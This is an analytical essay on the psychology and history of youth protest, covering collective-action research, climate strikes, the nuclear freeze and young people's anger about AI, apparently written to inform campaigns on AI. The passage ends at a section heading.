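Executives' warnings about AI are useful to campaigners because opponents cannot easily dismiss executives as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. But the warnings are also suspect, because executives profit from AI and continue to develop it. An article in The Wire Science suggests that companies draw attention to a hypothetical catastrophe because doing so costs them much less than dealing with the harms they already cause. Many young Americans probably share this suspicion, since few trust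 businesses to use AI responsibly.

In response, Evan Greer, director of Fight for the Future, urged the public to believe executives about the danger but not to let them write the rules, which could entrench the largest companies. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected.

Irreplaceable's website claims that the executives admit to building a "doomsday machine" and do not care as long as they make money. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month and had previously worked at OpenAI, made a more defensible charge when he accused both companies of racing ahead and gambling with people's lives. He also resembles the former defence insiders who spoke for the peace movement, because he knows the industry but no longer works for either company.

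The executives' calls also make it harder to say who is to blame. If each company would slow down but fears its rivals would not, the problem begins to look like competition itself, and Gamson thought such abstract causes would not make people indignant. Campaigners can reply that the executives chose to enter the race. They can also turn to lawmakers, who can slow every American company at once and must face voters.

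## Identity, emotion and the belief that protest can work

Many social psychologists use the social identity model of collective action to explain which of a campaign's sympathizers go on to protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) built the model from three older explanations that researchers had often treated as rivals. In this model, felt injustice, efficacy (the belief that protest can work) and identification with a group each make people more likely to protest on the group's behalf.

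Identity directly motivates people to act and also strengthens the other two motives. For example, a nurse who thinks of herself mainly as an individual may compare her pay with a colleague's. If she thinks of herself as one of the nurses, she is more likely to compare nurses' pay with doctors', to resent the difference on every nurse's behalf, and to believe that nurses could win a strike.

### How well the model predicts protest

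Van Zomeren and colleagues tested the model by pooling 182 independent samples from earlier research, of which 65 included a measure of perceived injustice, 53 of efficacy and 64 of identity. The average correlation with support for protest, intention to protest or actual protest was .35 for injustice, .34 for efficacy and .38 for identity. Psychologists conventionally call correlations of this size medium.

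Van Zomeren and colleagues used 27 samples with measures of all three motives to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. Injustice and efficacy each had an effect of .28, and identity had a direct effect of .21. Identity also predicted injustice (.26) and efficacy (.19), which gives it an indirect effect of about .13 (.26 × .28 + .19 × .28). If the model is right, more than a third of identity's total effect on protest comes from making people feel more wronged and more powerful.

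Feelings about unfair treatment predicted protest better than judgements that the treatment was unfair (.49 against .34). Identifying with a movement predicted protest better than identifying with the group it represents (.43 against .34). A woman who calls herself a feminist is, on average, more willing to march for women's rights than one who only feels a strong tie to other women. Van Zomeren and colleagues suggest that people who identify with a movement feel an inner obligation to take part.

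Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, repeated the analysis with 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 people. They added a fourth motive, morality, and found that each of the four had a medium-sized effect of its own. The motives also predicted action by supporters outside the disadvantaged group, so the model can cover parents or pensioners who join a young people's protest.

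Most of the correlations are weaker for what people do than for what they support or intend:

| Motive | Intention, 2008 | Behaviour, 2008 | Support or intention, 2021 | Behaviour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | .37 | .30 | .43 | .30 |
| Injustice | .36 | .21 | .39 | .25 |
| Efficacy | .36 | .25 | .40 | .24 |
| Morality | – | – | .36 | .35 |

Morality may be an exception, but its figure for behaviour comes from only ten samples. A correlation of .25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people in whether they act. The model therefore leaves out much of what decides whether someone turns up, including whether anybody asked them and whether they had to work that day. Even the figures for behaviour are partly self-reported.

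Most of the studies measured motives and protest at the same time, so they can't show which caused the other. The psychologists Becker and Tausch argue that people who join a march may come away angrier, more confident and more attached to the movement. Van Zomeren and colleagues reply that effects were about as large in studies able to test cause, such as experiments, as in the others. This supports a causal role for the motives but doesn't settle the question, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how strongly the researchers manipulated the motive. In the 2021 analysis, only six to nine samples per motive allowed conclusions about cause.

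There is little sign that young people's protest needs a separate theory. The 2008 analysis found that injustice predicted protest more strongly in younger samples, but the difference shrank when the researchers accounted for how each study measured injustice, and the larger 2021 analysis found no such difference. Morality mattered slightly less in older samples. Comparing the average ages of samples is a crude test, but it suggests that young and old people differ more in how angry or confident they are than in how those feelings affect whether they protest.

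### When worry leads to action

Climate research offers a good deal of evidence about worried young people. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, conducted in May and June 2021, with 1,000 each in Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. Overall, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 57% said it made them angry and 56% said it made them feel powerless. Only 31% felt optimistic. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

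About 58% of respondents also thought that their own or other governments were betraying them or future generations, and those who felt more betrayed tended to be more worried (a correlation of .43). This sense of betrayal is close to the model's concept of felt injustice. But Hickman and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had protested, so their survey cannot show whether these feelings led to protest. The yes-or-no questions may also have encouraged people to say yes, and the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The campaigning organization Avaaz funded the work but had no part in the analysis.

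A mass movement can evidently form even when many young people feel powerless, since millions of them had joined climate strikes two years earlier. A movement needs only a minority, and its members may be the people who feel least powerless. Some respondents may also have felt powerless because the strikes had changed less than they hoped.

Studies that measured action or the intention to act have mixed findings on anxiety. *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act* found that only fear and anger consistently predicted people's intentions, with little evidence that climate anxiety had any effect. It also cites a study in which anger was associated with more activism, while anxious people were less likely to join climate action. However, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British study, found that anxious people were more likely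 to engage in activism across age groups. Among older adolescents in northern California, activism rose with both positive and negative feelings about the climate, according to *Hope and Fear*.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "anxiety", which can mean either strong concern or distress that makes it hard to study or sleep. Concern gives people a reason to act, but severe distress may leave them unable to. Anger probably leads to protest more reliably than either, because angry people want to confront whoever is responsible, while anxious people may get some relief by avoiding the subject.

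People's values also affect whether they act on their worry. *Youth Perspectives on the Climate Crisis* (Kramer, van de Wetering and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 327 people aged 13 to 28 in and around Rotterdam in December 2023. Worry was more closely linked to climate-friendly behaviour among people who enjoyed it or felt internal pressure, such as guilt, to do it. People who considered such behaviour personally important did more of it regardless of how worried they were. Worry also went with lower wellbeing, whatever people's motives. The survey measured behaviour with a single question that gave sorting waste and taking short showers as examples alongside protest, so these results may not hold for protest alone.

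Applied to AI, the Dutch findings suggest that campaigners do not need to make young people more worried. Someone who cares about writing her own essays, or about fair treatment at work, may act on that value without worrying about AI. Frightening people further could harm their wellbeing without bringing them to a protest.

Angry people do not always choose peaceful protest. Becker and Tausch point to people who respond to injustice with contempt for the authorities rather than anger. Some research links contempt, together with a belief that the group cannot win, to violent protest. But the evidence on that belief is mixed, because people who justify radical action sometimes think their group is more effective.

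### Belief in success and the "Greta Thunberg effect"

*The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a young public figure might strengthen people's belief that they can win, using a nationally representative survey of 1,303 American adults from November 2019. Respondents said how familiar they were with Thunberg and how likely "people like you, working together" were to affect what governments and businesses did about global warming. They also said whether they would take each of 13 actions, such as attending a rally, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

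People who were more familiar with Thunberg were more willing to act. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity was associated with 0.15 points more willingness, after adjusting for age and political ideology. Someone extremely familiar with her would therefore score about 0.6 points higher on willingness than someone not at all familiar with her. Efficacy accounted for nearly half of this link (47%). After further adjustment for support for climate activists in general, the link fell to 0.10 points.

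People who already wanted to act may have paid more attention to Thunberg, so these results do not establish that she made anyone more confident. Sabherwal and colleagues found that this reverse explanation fitted their data less well, but a single survey cannot show which came first. Willingness to act correlated much more strongly with efficacy (.61) than with familiarity with Thunberg (.28).

The researchers expected Thunberg to matter most to younger adults but found no difference by age. They suggest that teenagers, whom the survey largely left out, might identify with her most. Political ideology did make a difference. Liberals who knew more about her were more willing to act, and efficacy accounted for only part of that link. Among conservatives, the only link was through efficacy, and it was weaker.

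A famous young campaigner on AI might likewise inspire people of all ages but have less effect on one side of politics. That would be a particular loss for AI campaigners, because Democrats and Republicans are about equally worried about AI. Campaigners might do better with several spokespeople who have different politics.

Sabherwal and colleagues also note that people judge their group's power partly by its past success. Thunberg's appearances at the United Nations and the US Congress could serve as evidence that young people were making progress. In campaigns about AI, students can see whether a school changes its rules on chatbots or a town refuses a data centre, but it is much harder for them to see whether protest has made AI companies more cautious. Local campaigns may therefore be better at building confidence, even if their aims are smaller.

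Too much confidence can also be a problem. Van Zomeren and colleagues describe an argument that people who are sure of success will expect change to come whether or not they take part. Young people who are sure lawmakers will eventually control AI may therefore be as hard to mobilize as those who think nobody can.

### Young people's anger about AI

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) gives fuller results from the survey that found more anger about AI among Americans aged 14 to 29. According to Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), Gallup conducted it between 24 February and 4 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. These are the shares who agreed that AI gave them each feeling:

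| Feeling | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | about 42% | 42% |
| Anger | 22% | 31% |
| Excitement | 36% | 22% |
| Hope | 27% | 18% |

If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the margin of error for a change between the two years is roughly 5 points, so chance would not easily explain any of the three shifts. Curiosity was still the most common feeling in 2026, at 49%.

Anger predicts protest better than anxiety does, so the model implies that more young Americans were open to protesting about AI in 2026 than in 2025, because anger had risen even though anxiety had not. This depends on whether they felt that someone had wronged a group they belonged to, and Gallup asked only whether AI made them angry. A person can be angry that a chatbot keeps getting an answer wrong without blaming anyone for an injustice.

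The fall in hope is harder to interpret. Sabherwal and colleagues describe hope that change is possible as a prerequisite for believing in the group's power to achieve it. Psychologists tested this idea in two experiments, on the privatization of health services in the United Kingdom and gun control in the United States. Belief in the group's power predicted willingness to act only when hope was high. In another experiment, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where hope was already low, raising people's belief in their group's power did not make them more willing to act.

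Young people's anger is more likely to end in resignation than in protest if they have little hope of changing how companies and governments handle AI. But Gallup measured a different kind of hope, which was whether AI itself made people hopeful. A student who expects AI to ruin her career may still be very hopeful about a campaign to restrict it. Low hope about AI could even help such a campaign, since people who expect great things from the technology have less reason to want it slowed.

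Gallup's questions therefore don't measure whether people believe collective action can work or whether they would protest. Pollsters could adapt Sabherwal and colleagues' questions, asking people of different ages whether "people like you, working together" can influence AI companies and whether they would attend a protest if a friend asked. Some of those who said yes would not turn up, so researchers would need to contact them again after a real protest to find out who went.

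Comparisons with the climate movement are also uncertain. In the survey by Hickman and colleagues, 48% of Americans aged 16 to 25 said climate change made them angry, compared with Gallup's 31% for AI. However, Gallup let respondents neither agree nor disagree, while Hickman and colleagues offered only "yes", "no" and "prefer not to say". Some people with mild feelings would probably have answered "yes" in the climate survey but chosen the middle option in Gallup's.

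### Users and critics

Many young people use the technology that angers them. In Gallup's survey, 51% used AI at least weekly, including 22% who used it daily, and only 19% never used it. Feelings differed greatly with use:

| Feeling | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 69% | 28% |
| Excitement | 44% | 4% |
| Hope | 38% | 2% |
| Anxiety | 28% | 60% |
| Anger | 18% | 59% |

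Nevertheless, nearly two-thirds of the angry respondents used AI at least every few months. People who never use AI made up about 19% of the sample and 59% of them were angry, so angry non-users were about 11% of the sample, compared with 31% who were angry overall. A campaign that treated using AI as disloyal would therefore exclude most of the young people who are angry about AI.

It is unclear whether using AI makes people less willing to oppose it. Regular users may come to value AI or depend on it, and may feel like hypocrites at a protest. But they may also be less angry because people who dislike AI avoid it. Among young people who use AI daily, excitement fell by 18 points in a year and hope by 11, while anger and anxiety stayed about the same. The overall rise in anger must therefore have come mainly from people who use AI less.

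Dependence on AI can also be a source of grievance. Eight in ten respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that using AI to finish tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. A student who thinks AI is weakening her mind but fears falling behind without it has a reason to want rules that apply to everyone. She could protest for such rules without having to give up AI on her own.

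Career hopes may reduce support for a freeze more than for other demands. Among school pupils, 48% thought they would need to know how to use AI in their careers, and 52% thought they would for college or other further study. The share who expected to leave school knowing how to use AI in daily life rose by 12 points in a year, to 56%. Pupils preparing for a career with AI have something to lose from a freeze, and students of AI have more to lose. Both groups could support safety rules or better treatment of junior workers without putting their plans at risk.

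Mobilization may face a further obstacle because, in the theory of identity that van Zomeren and colleagues build on, members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to act together if they can leave it for a better-placed one. A graduate who fears AI can retrain or learn to use AI better than other applicants, whereas a woman facing discrimination cannot easily escape it by changing groups. If enough graduates believe this will work for them, they will compete with each other instead of protesting. A graduate who has retrained and still cannot find work may be easier to recruit.

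Pupils may also blame each other. The Walton Family Foundation reports that 41% of pupils believed most or all of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they were not supposed to. A pupil who resents this cheating has a grievance against classmates rather than a company. She may also doubt that they would join a protest against a tool they rely on.

### Which group would young people act for?

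"Generation Z" is a weak basis for protest because few people have to defend the label and it covers both AI's keenest users and its angriest critics. Students and workers may have more in common with each other. In their 2008 analysis, van Zomeren and colleagues counted students, farmers, nurses and factory workers as vocational groups. In such groups, protest correlated at .46 with injustice and .45 with efficacy, compared with .31 and .30 in groups based on stigma, politics, nationality or ethnicity. These differences became uncertain after adjustment for research methods and, in the case of injustice, for age.

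Vocational groups usually protest against something specific and recent, such as higher tuition fees, which may explain the stronger correlations. Across all groups, injustice and efficacy predicted protest better when the disadvantage came from a particular event or decision than when it was built into society. Identity predicted protest about equally well in both cases (.40 and .39). Students and illustrators may therefore respond more readily to a particular decision, such as a university signing a contract with an AI company or a publisher choosing to use AI images, than to AI's effects on society as a whole.

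Many young people have work-related reasons to be critical of AI, but their reasons can differ. Among employed members of Generation Z, 48% thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% in 2025. An illustrator may want companies to stop training AI on her drawings, while a junior programmer may want her employer to keep hiring beginners. Both could join a broad campaign, but each might feel more loyal to others in her field than to her generation.

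Gender and race may also affect who joins. Young men and Black members of Generation Z used AI somewhat more than others and were much less inclined to think it very likely that AI would make learning harder. Women of all ages are more worried about AI than men, so young women may be easier for campaigners to recruit. If most participants were young women, some young men might decide the campaign was not for them.

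Parents are more likely to be allies than opponents. Gallup found that 59% of school pupils had talked with their parents about AI, and 79% of those had discussed the risk of relying on it too much. Children whose parents often use AI also tend to use it often. Parents can let a teenager miss school for a protest, or go along themselves, but young people who share a cause with their parents have less reason to see their generation as a separate side.

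## How the school climate strikes grew and declined

On 20 August 2018, three weeks before a general election, 15-year-old Greta Thunberg skipped school and sat alone outside the Swedish parliament with a sign. Thirteen months later, organizers counted 7.6 million participants in one week of climate protests. Fridays for Future, the movement that grew from her strike, still exists in 2026 but is much smaller.

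### From one striker to millions

The strikes grew slowly at first. Pupils in several other Swedish cities copied Thunberg that autumn, and on 2 November 2018 people held strikes in 19 places across Sweden, according to *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, 2019). Before March 2019, the weekly strike in Stockholm never drew more than a couple of hundred people. In Australia, pupils aged about 14 in the small city of Castlemaine began striking in October 2018, and 20 to 50 took part each time.

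In 2019 the movement began to coordinate strikes worldwide, on 15 March, 24 May, 20 to 27 September and 29 November. Fridays for Future publishes its own counts for some of these dates and later ones, each covering a full week:

| Week of | Countries | Events | People | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2018 | 13 | 160 | 27,000 | 11% |
| 15 March 2019 | 152 | 3,265 | 2.6 million | 38% |
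| 20 September 2019 | 182 | 5,800 | 4.4 million | 60% |
| 27 September 2019 | 182 | 4,110 | 4.3 million | 49% |
| 29 November 2019 | 163 | 3,822 | 1.2 million | 22% |
| 24 April 2020 | 98 | 856 | 290,000 | 12% |
| 25 September 2020 | 110 | 1,482 | 330,000 | 49% |
| 24 September 2021 | 122 | 2,065 | 1.5 million | 46% |
| 23 September 2022 | 116 | 969 | 710,000 | 51% |
| 3 March 2023 | 78 | 605 | 470,000 | 45% |

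The reporting rate is apparently the share of events for which someone sent in a turnout figure, so totals for weeks with very different rates are hard to compare.

Other counts differ widely. For March 2019, Wahlström and colleagues give 1.6 million people, a million fewer than the movement's own count. For September, Global Climate Strike (2019), the organizers' joint website, gives 7.6 million people at more than 6,100 events in 185 countries, while the two September weeks in the table add up to 8.8 million. Both September totals probably count people twice if they marched on both Fridays, so fewer individuals took part.

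No independent worldwide count seems to exist, but researchers estimated turnout in some cities. *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba and colleagues, 2020) gives estimates for Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö on 27 September that add up to between 46,500 and 61,500 people, which makes the organizers' figure of 70,000 for all of Sweden that day plausible. For Berlin a week earlier, the researchers could only narrow turnout to between 100,000 and 270,000. The organizers' totals are only a rough guide, but even if they are far off, the September strikes were several times bigger than those in March. In Germany, turnout rose from an estimated 300,000 to 1.4 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *“Fridays for Future” strikes have expanded far beyond just students*.

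### What let the strikes spread

A school strike is easy to copy. A single pupil can start one on a Friday with just a sign, without money, permission or an organization. Absence from school attracts attention that a Saturday march might not. The risk is usually small, since a pupil who misses an afternoon of lessons loses no wages.

Schools also bring together hundreds of people of the same age who already know each other, so the movement could organize through a network that already existed. Protest researchers call such a network a mobilizing structure. In Stockholm, the plan for March 2019 was only a rally beside the parliament. Days before the rally, some school classes announced that they would meet at a nearby square and walk there together. More classes joined them, and in the end the whole crowd marched. The organizer had hoped for just over 1,000 people, and between 3,000 and 5,000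 came.

Social media let pupils see strikes in other towns and find out when and where their own would take place. The movement takes its name from a hashtag. But in March 2019, early in the movement, 55% of pupils learned of the strike mainly from people they knew, and 34% mainly from social media.

Climate organizations had spent years building skills that the pupils lacked. After the first strikes in Castlemaine, the Australian Youth Climate Coalition, a youth-led group with more than 150,000 members, helped the pupils make a website and plan a campaign, and ran workshops on organizing. This support made it easier for pupils elsewhere in Australia to strike. By September 2019, 73 trade unions and 820 civil society groups were backing the global strike.

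Strikers could point to the scientific agreement on climate change when asked what children knew about energy policy. Thunberg told politicians to listen to "united science" and said that children should not have to supply the solutions. In the March survey, 79% of protesters agreed that governments must act on what climate scientists say even if most people are opposed. Some critics objected that science cannot settle moral and political questions, such as who should pay for cutting emissions, but leaving those questions open let people with different politics march together.

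The strikers also had deadlines. According to Fortune (2019), they wanted countries to commit to 100% renewable power, preferably by 2030, to limit warming to 1.5°C. They timed the September strikes to pressure a United Nations climate summit in New York. On 20 September, protesters gathered in Berlin near where Chancellor Angela Merkel's government was settling a package of climate measures, as Fortune reported that day. Such events are modest political opportunities because they give protesters a date on which politicians must announce something, even though they don't make politicians agree with the protesters.

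Education officials in New York City gave all 1.1 million pupils permission to attend the September strike, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. This raised turnout but made the strike less of an act of disobedience.

### Who took part in 2019

Two international teams surveyed the strikers using the same method. In March, Wahlström and colleagues covered 13 cities in nine European countries and received 1,905 responses. In September, de Moor and colleagues covered 19 cities, including New York, Mexico City and Sydney, and received 3,154.

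Interviewers tend to pick people who look approachable, so a second researcher counted rows of marchers and pointed out whom to approach. The interviewer then handed that person a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire. Depending on the city, 12% to 30% of those approached completed it in March, and 8% to 34% in September.

The researchers also held on-the-spot interviews with about one in five of the people they approached, which let them check who later failed to complete the questionnaire. In Stockholm in March, 76% of those interviewed were under 20, compared with 54% of those who completed the questionnaire. The surveys also mostly left out children under 14 or 15. For both reasons, they probably understate how young the crowds were.

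| | March 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 21 | 28 |
| Aged 14 to 19 | 45% | 31% |
| Women and girls | 58% | 59% |

The marchers were older in September than in March mainly because the organizers invited adults to join. In Sweden, 80% of the September marchers were 26 or over, twice the share in March, according to Uppsala University's *Growing number of adults on climate strikes in solidarity with young people* (2020). The number of teenagers still rose, from about 700,000 to 2.4 million, if the surveyed cities were typical and the total turnouts of 1.6 million in March and 7.6 million in September are roughly right.

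Girls and young women made up about 66% of the school pupils surveyed in March and about 72% of the youngest group surveyed in September. Women averaged 47% of participants at earlier demonstrations surveyed in the same way. Wahlström and colleagues suggest that the movement's mostly female leaders may have attracted them, but call this speculation. The pupils also tended to come from educated families; in March, 71% had at least one parent with a university degree.

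The March strike was the first demonstration for 38% of the pupils. The share ranged from 23% in Brussels to 51% in Bremen. First-time protesters usually make up about 10% of a demonstration. Part of the difference is due to age, because a 15-year-old has had few chances to protest.

In March, only about 10% of pupils and 8% of adults at the strikes agreed that governments could be relied on to solve environmental problems. Yet 91% of participants wanted to put pressure on politicians, even though only about half thought the demonstration would be quite or very effective in getting politicians to keep their promises on global warming.

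### Free time and personal ties

School pupils are freer from work and family commitments than almost anyone else. The sociologist Doug McAdam called this freedom biographical availability. Pupils are also used to being in the same place at the same time, so a Friday strike suits them better than it does their parents.

But availability explains little about the rise and fall of the strikes. Teenagers had as few jobs and children in 2017, before the strikes began, as in 2019. Availability also does not fully explain who came, since people aged 46 and over made up almost half of the September crowds in Stockholm, Sydney, Brussels and New York. Some were probably retired, but many must have had jobs.

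Personal ties may explain more. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), McAdam compared 720 people who went to Mississippi for Freedom Summer in 1964 with 241 who applied but did not go. Both groups had volunteered, so belief in the cause could not easily explain the difference. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had more civil rights experience, and above all had more and closer ties to other participants. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* examined a 1980s American campaign in solidarity with Nicaragua. It also found that personal ties mattered, but it raised doubts about biographical availability.

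The climate surveys fit this account. In March 2019, a third of pupils said that someone had personally asked them to come. Of these, 71% named a friend and about half named a schoolmate. About 87% of pupils marched with friends and fewer than 3% came alone, while about 20% of adults came alone. In addition, 72% of pupils had themselves asked at least one other person to come.

However, the evidence is weaker than McAdam's because the researchers surveyed only people who came. Friends may also have invited some of the pupils who stayed at home. People who invite others are also more likely to attend, which inflates the share of recruiters in the crowd. A better test would compare pupils at the same school who did and did not strike. A climate strike is also much safer than Freedom Summer, during which three civil rights workers were murdered, so people may need less encouragement from friends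 to join one.

Personal ties seem to have become less important as the strikes became familiar. Between March and September, the share of participants aged 25 or under who came alone rose from 5% to 9%. The share of young people who learned about the strike mainly from friends fell from 33% to 24%, while the share who relied on social media rose from 34% to 45%. De Moor and colleagues take this as a sign that the movement had become established. The shift may also have made the movement more fragile, since people who come alone after seeing a post have no companions expecting them at the next strike.

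### Did one girl or adult organizations cause the strikes?

In *Strike Statistics*, Fridays for Future describes its history as running "from one solitary school striking girl" to one of the biggest demonstrations of all time. Thunberg invented the form of protest that others copied and made it famous. In March 2019, 45% of pupils said she had affected their decision to join quite a lot or very much. She may also have strengthened some people's belief that they could succeed.

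But more than half of the pupils did not credit her with much influence on their decision, and her effect was smaller in Brussels, where Belgian pupils had well-known leaders of their own. Between March and September, her reported influence on young people fell in every country with comparable figures except Sweden, while turnout grew several times over. Her fame also cannot explain the later decline, because she remained well known while the crowds shrank. Her example probably explains why the protests began when they did and why they were school strikes, but not how large they became.

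The start of the movement does not fit well with the opposite account, in which adult organizations mobilized children. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups had organized climate protests in Sweden since at least 2006, but these had not led to anything similar. In March 2019, only about 10% of pupils supported an environmental organization as members or donors, compared with 35% of adults. About one in twenty pupils said a teacher had personally invited them, and about as many named a parent. These were 17% and 15% of the pupils whom someone had personally invited.

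These figures could miss indirect help, since a pupil who comes with a friend may not know who paid for the stage or trained the organizer. Adult organizations also mattered more to the growth between March and September, when unions and charities publicly backed the strikes and older people joined in large numbers. Neither account explains both stages, because pupils started the movement and brought each other to it, and organizations then helped it reach people outside schools.

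### The decline after 2019

The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the strikes in early 2020. Governments restricted gatherings and closed schools, so pupils had no lessons to walk out of and rarely saw the classmates they would have recruited. The strike of 24 April 2020 moved largely online. The movement listed 856 events for that week, down from 3,822 at the end of November 2019.

It is less clear whether the decline began before the pandemic. The movement's count of participants fell by about 70% between late September and late November 2019, but the reporting rate also fell by more than half, and the number of events fell by only 7%. Much of the apparent drop in turnout may therefore come from missing reports.

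The pandemic also doesn't easily explain why the crowds did not return. Turnout recovered to 1.5 million in September 2021, helped by a German federal election two days after the strike, then halved by September 2022, when most countries had lifted their restrictions. Compared with the week of 20 September 2019, the numbers of people and events were both down by more than 80%, while the average event had only shrunk from about 770 people to 730. If these figures are right, the movement shrank mainly because it disappeared from most places, rather than because crowds got smaller. However, some local groups may have kept striking without registering their events, in which case the figures exaggerate the loss.

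A movement based in schools loses its most experienced members every year, and a long closure makes them much harder to replace. The 17-year-olds who led strikes in 2019 had mostly left school by the time classrooms reopened, and many had been unable to train successors.

Repetition probably weakened the strikes too. A school strike costs the government almost nothing, unlike a workers' strike, which can cost an employer money for as long as it lasts, so it works mainly by attracting attention. In several countries, the September 2019 strike was just another in a run of increasingly common climate demonstrations, according to de Moor and colleagues. Between March and September, protesters in most of the seven cities that both surveys covered also became less hopeful that policy could address climate change. People who had marched several times without seeing the change they wanted had less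 reason to march again.

Disagreements among the strikers became harder to ignore. They agreed that politicians should listen to scientists, but the September survey found them divided over whether cutting emissions could justify worse welfare provision and over how much depended on individuals changing how they lived. Later disputes were about race and war. The Auckland branch of New Zealand's school strike movement dissolved itself in 2021, calling itself a racist, white-dominated space. In October 2023 the German branch publicly distanced itself from the international group's posts about Israel and Gaza.

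By then, the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, rising prices and the war in Gaza were also competing with climate change for young people's time and for news coverage. Turnout figures don't measure how much each of these causes contributed to the decline. A loss of concern is unlikely to be the main cause, since most young people in the 2021 ten-country survey were still very or extremely worried about climate change.

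### The strikes in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether visible harm can revive a movement. The German branch of Fridays for Future called a national strike for 13 November and stated in its announcement, *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), that 16,000 people in Germany had died that summer because of the climate crisis. It scheduled the strike during the United Nations climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, so the protest also had a target with a fixed date.

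Tens of thousands of people took part in about 70 places, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Klimabewegung Fridays for Future mobilisiert bundesweit Zehntausende* (2026). Even 90,000 people would be about 6% of the turnout claimed for September 2019. Hundreds took part in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026). About 3,000 took part in Hamburg. Böhm (2026), in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, found that the crowds there and in Bremen were smaller than in earlier years but the tone was more confrontational. The Hamburg organizers asked protesters to spell out with their bodies a message telling Chancellor Friedrich Merz that he was responsible.

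Austria's movement declined less, at least in the capital. After a record-hot summer, organizers estimated that 10,000 people marched in Vienna on 16 October, according to News.at's *“Fridays For Future”-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026). That is a third of the researchers' estimate for the city in September 2019. Turnout in neither country returned to 2019 levels after the deadly summer, though it might have been even lower without the heat.

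Some of the activism has moved to other causes. On the day of the Vienna march, the environmental group Global 2000 called on the Austrian government to stop the rapid expansion of data centres, blaming the AI boom for heavy use of water and electricity. In Germany, pupils are still protesting. *Z wie Zukunft* (2026), in the left-wing newspaper analyse & kritik, describes a newer wave of youth protests and school strikes as having great potential, provided that the young protesters do not hold back.

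## Why other risks did or did not bring young people out

Most dangers never produce a movement, so studying the climate strikes alone can mislead. Sociologists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome being explained. For example, finding that every successful movement had a famous leader would prove little if causes that never produced a movement had famous leaders too.

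McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes a study in which he and Hilary Boudet avoided the problem by choosing 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects with significant environmental risks, whether or not anyone had protested. Only one community produced an opposition movement, which was tame and short-lived but accounted for 24 of the study's 28 protests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

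McAdam concludes that an objective threat is a poor predictor of protest. People must first see the threat as shared, and then they need a group through which to act, usually an existing one. In Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s, Black ministers turned their churches into such groups by making it part of a Christian's duty to stay off segregated buses.

Nuclear weapons and school shootings led to mass protest in the United States. Antibiotic resistance, pandemics and the harms of social media have not produced a mass youth movement, though all three have hurt many people.

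### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg urged peace groups to change their main demand, which was for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. She proposed that both countries stop together, because she thought most Americans would support that. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as saying that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people.

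Forsberg published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980, but few people noticed it until November, when western Massachusetts voted on a freeze. The freeze won in 59 of 62 towns, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Lovely (2026) notes in *Freeze AI!* that Ronald Reagan, who favoured a military build-up, carried the same districts in that day's presidential election.

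The nuclear freeze campaign worked hard to look mainstream. It turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to host it and set up its headquarters in St. Louis. Nearly all the major religious bodies endorsed the freeze, as did 25 national unions and associations of nurses and school administrators. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Support averaged 72% in 1983 polls.

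The campaign never got the freeze it demanded. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Reagan won re-election in 1984 against a party that had endorsed the freeze, and he never negotiated one. News coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the movement dwindled.

Wittner nevertheless considers the freeze campaign a success. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, met Western campaigners often and credited antiwar movements with influencing his thinking, and large arms reductions followed.

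The campaign probably changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war, given the timing and McFarlane's testimony. It is harder to judge how much it contributed to the arms reductions. By the time of the main treaties, the movement had shrunk, and the Soviet Union had a new leader and a failing economy. Some historians give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons or to his military build-up. Even Wittner's account depends on Gorbachev, and American campaigners played no part in his rise to power.

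### Frightened children and adult leaders

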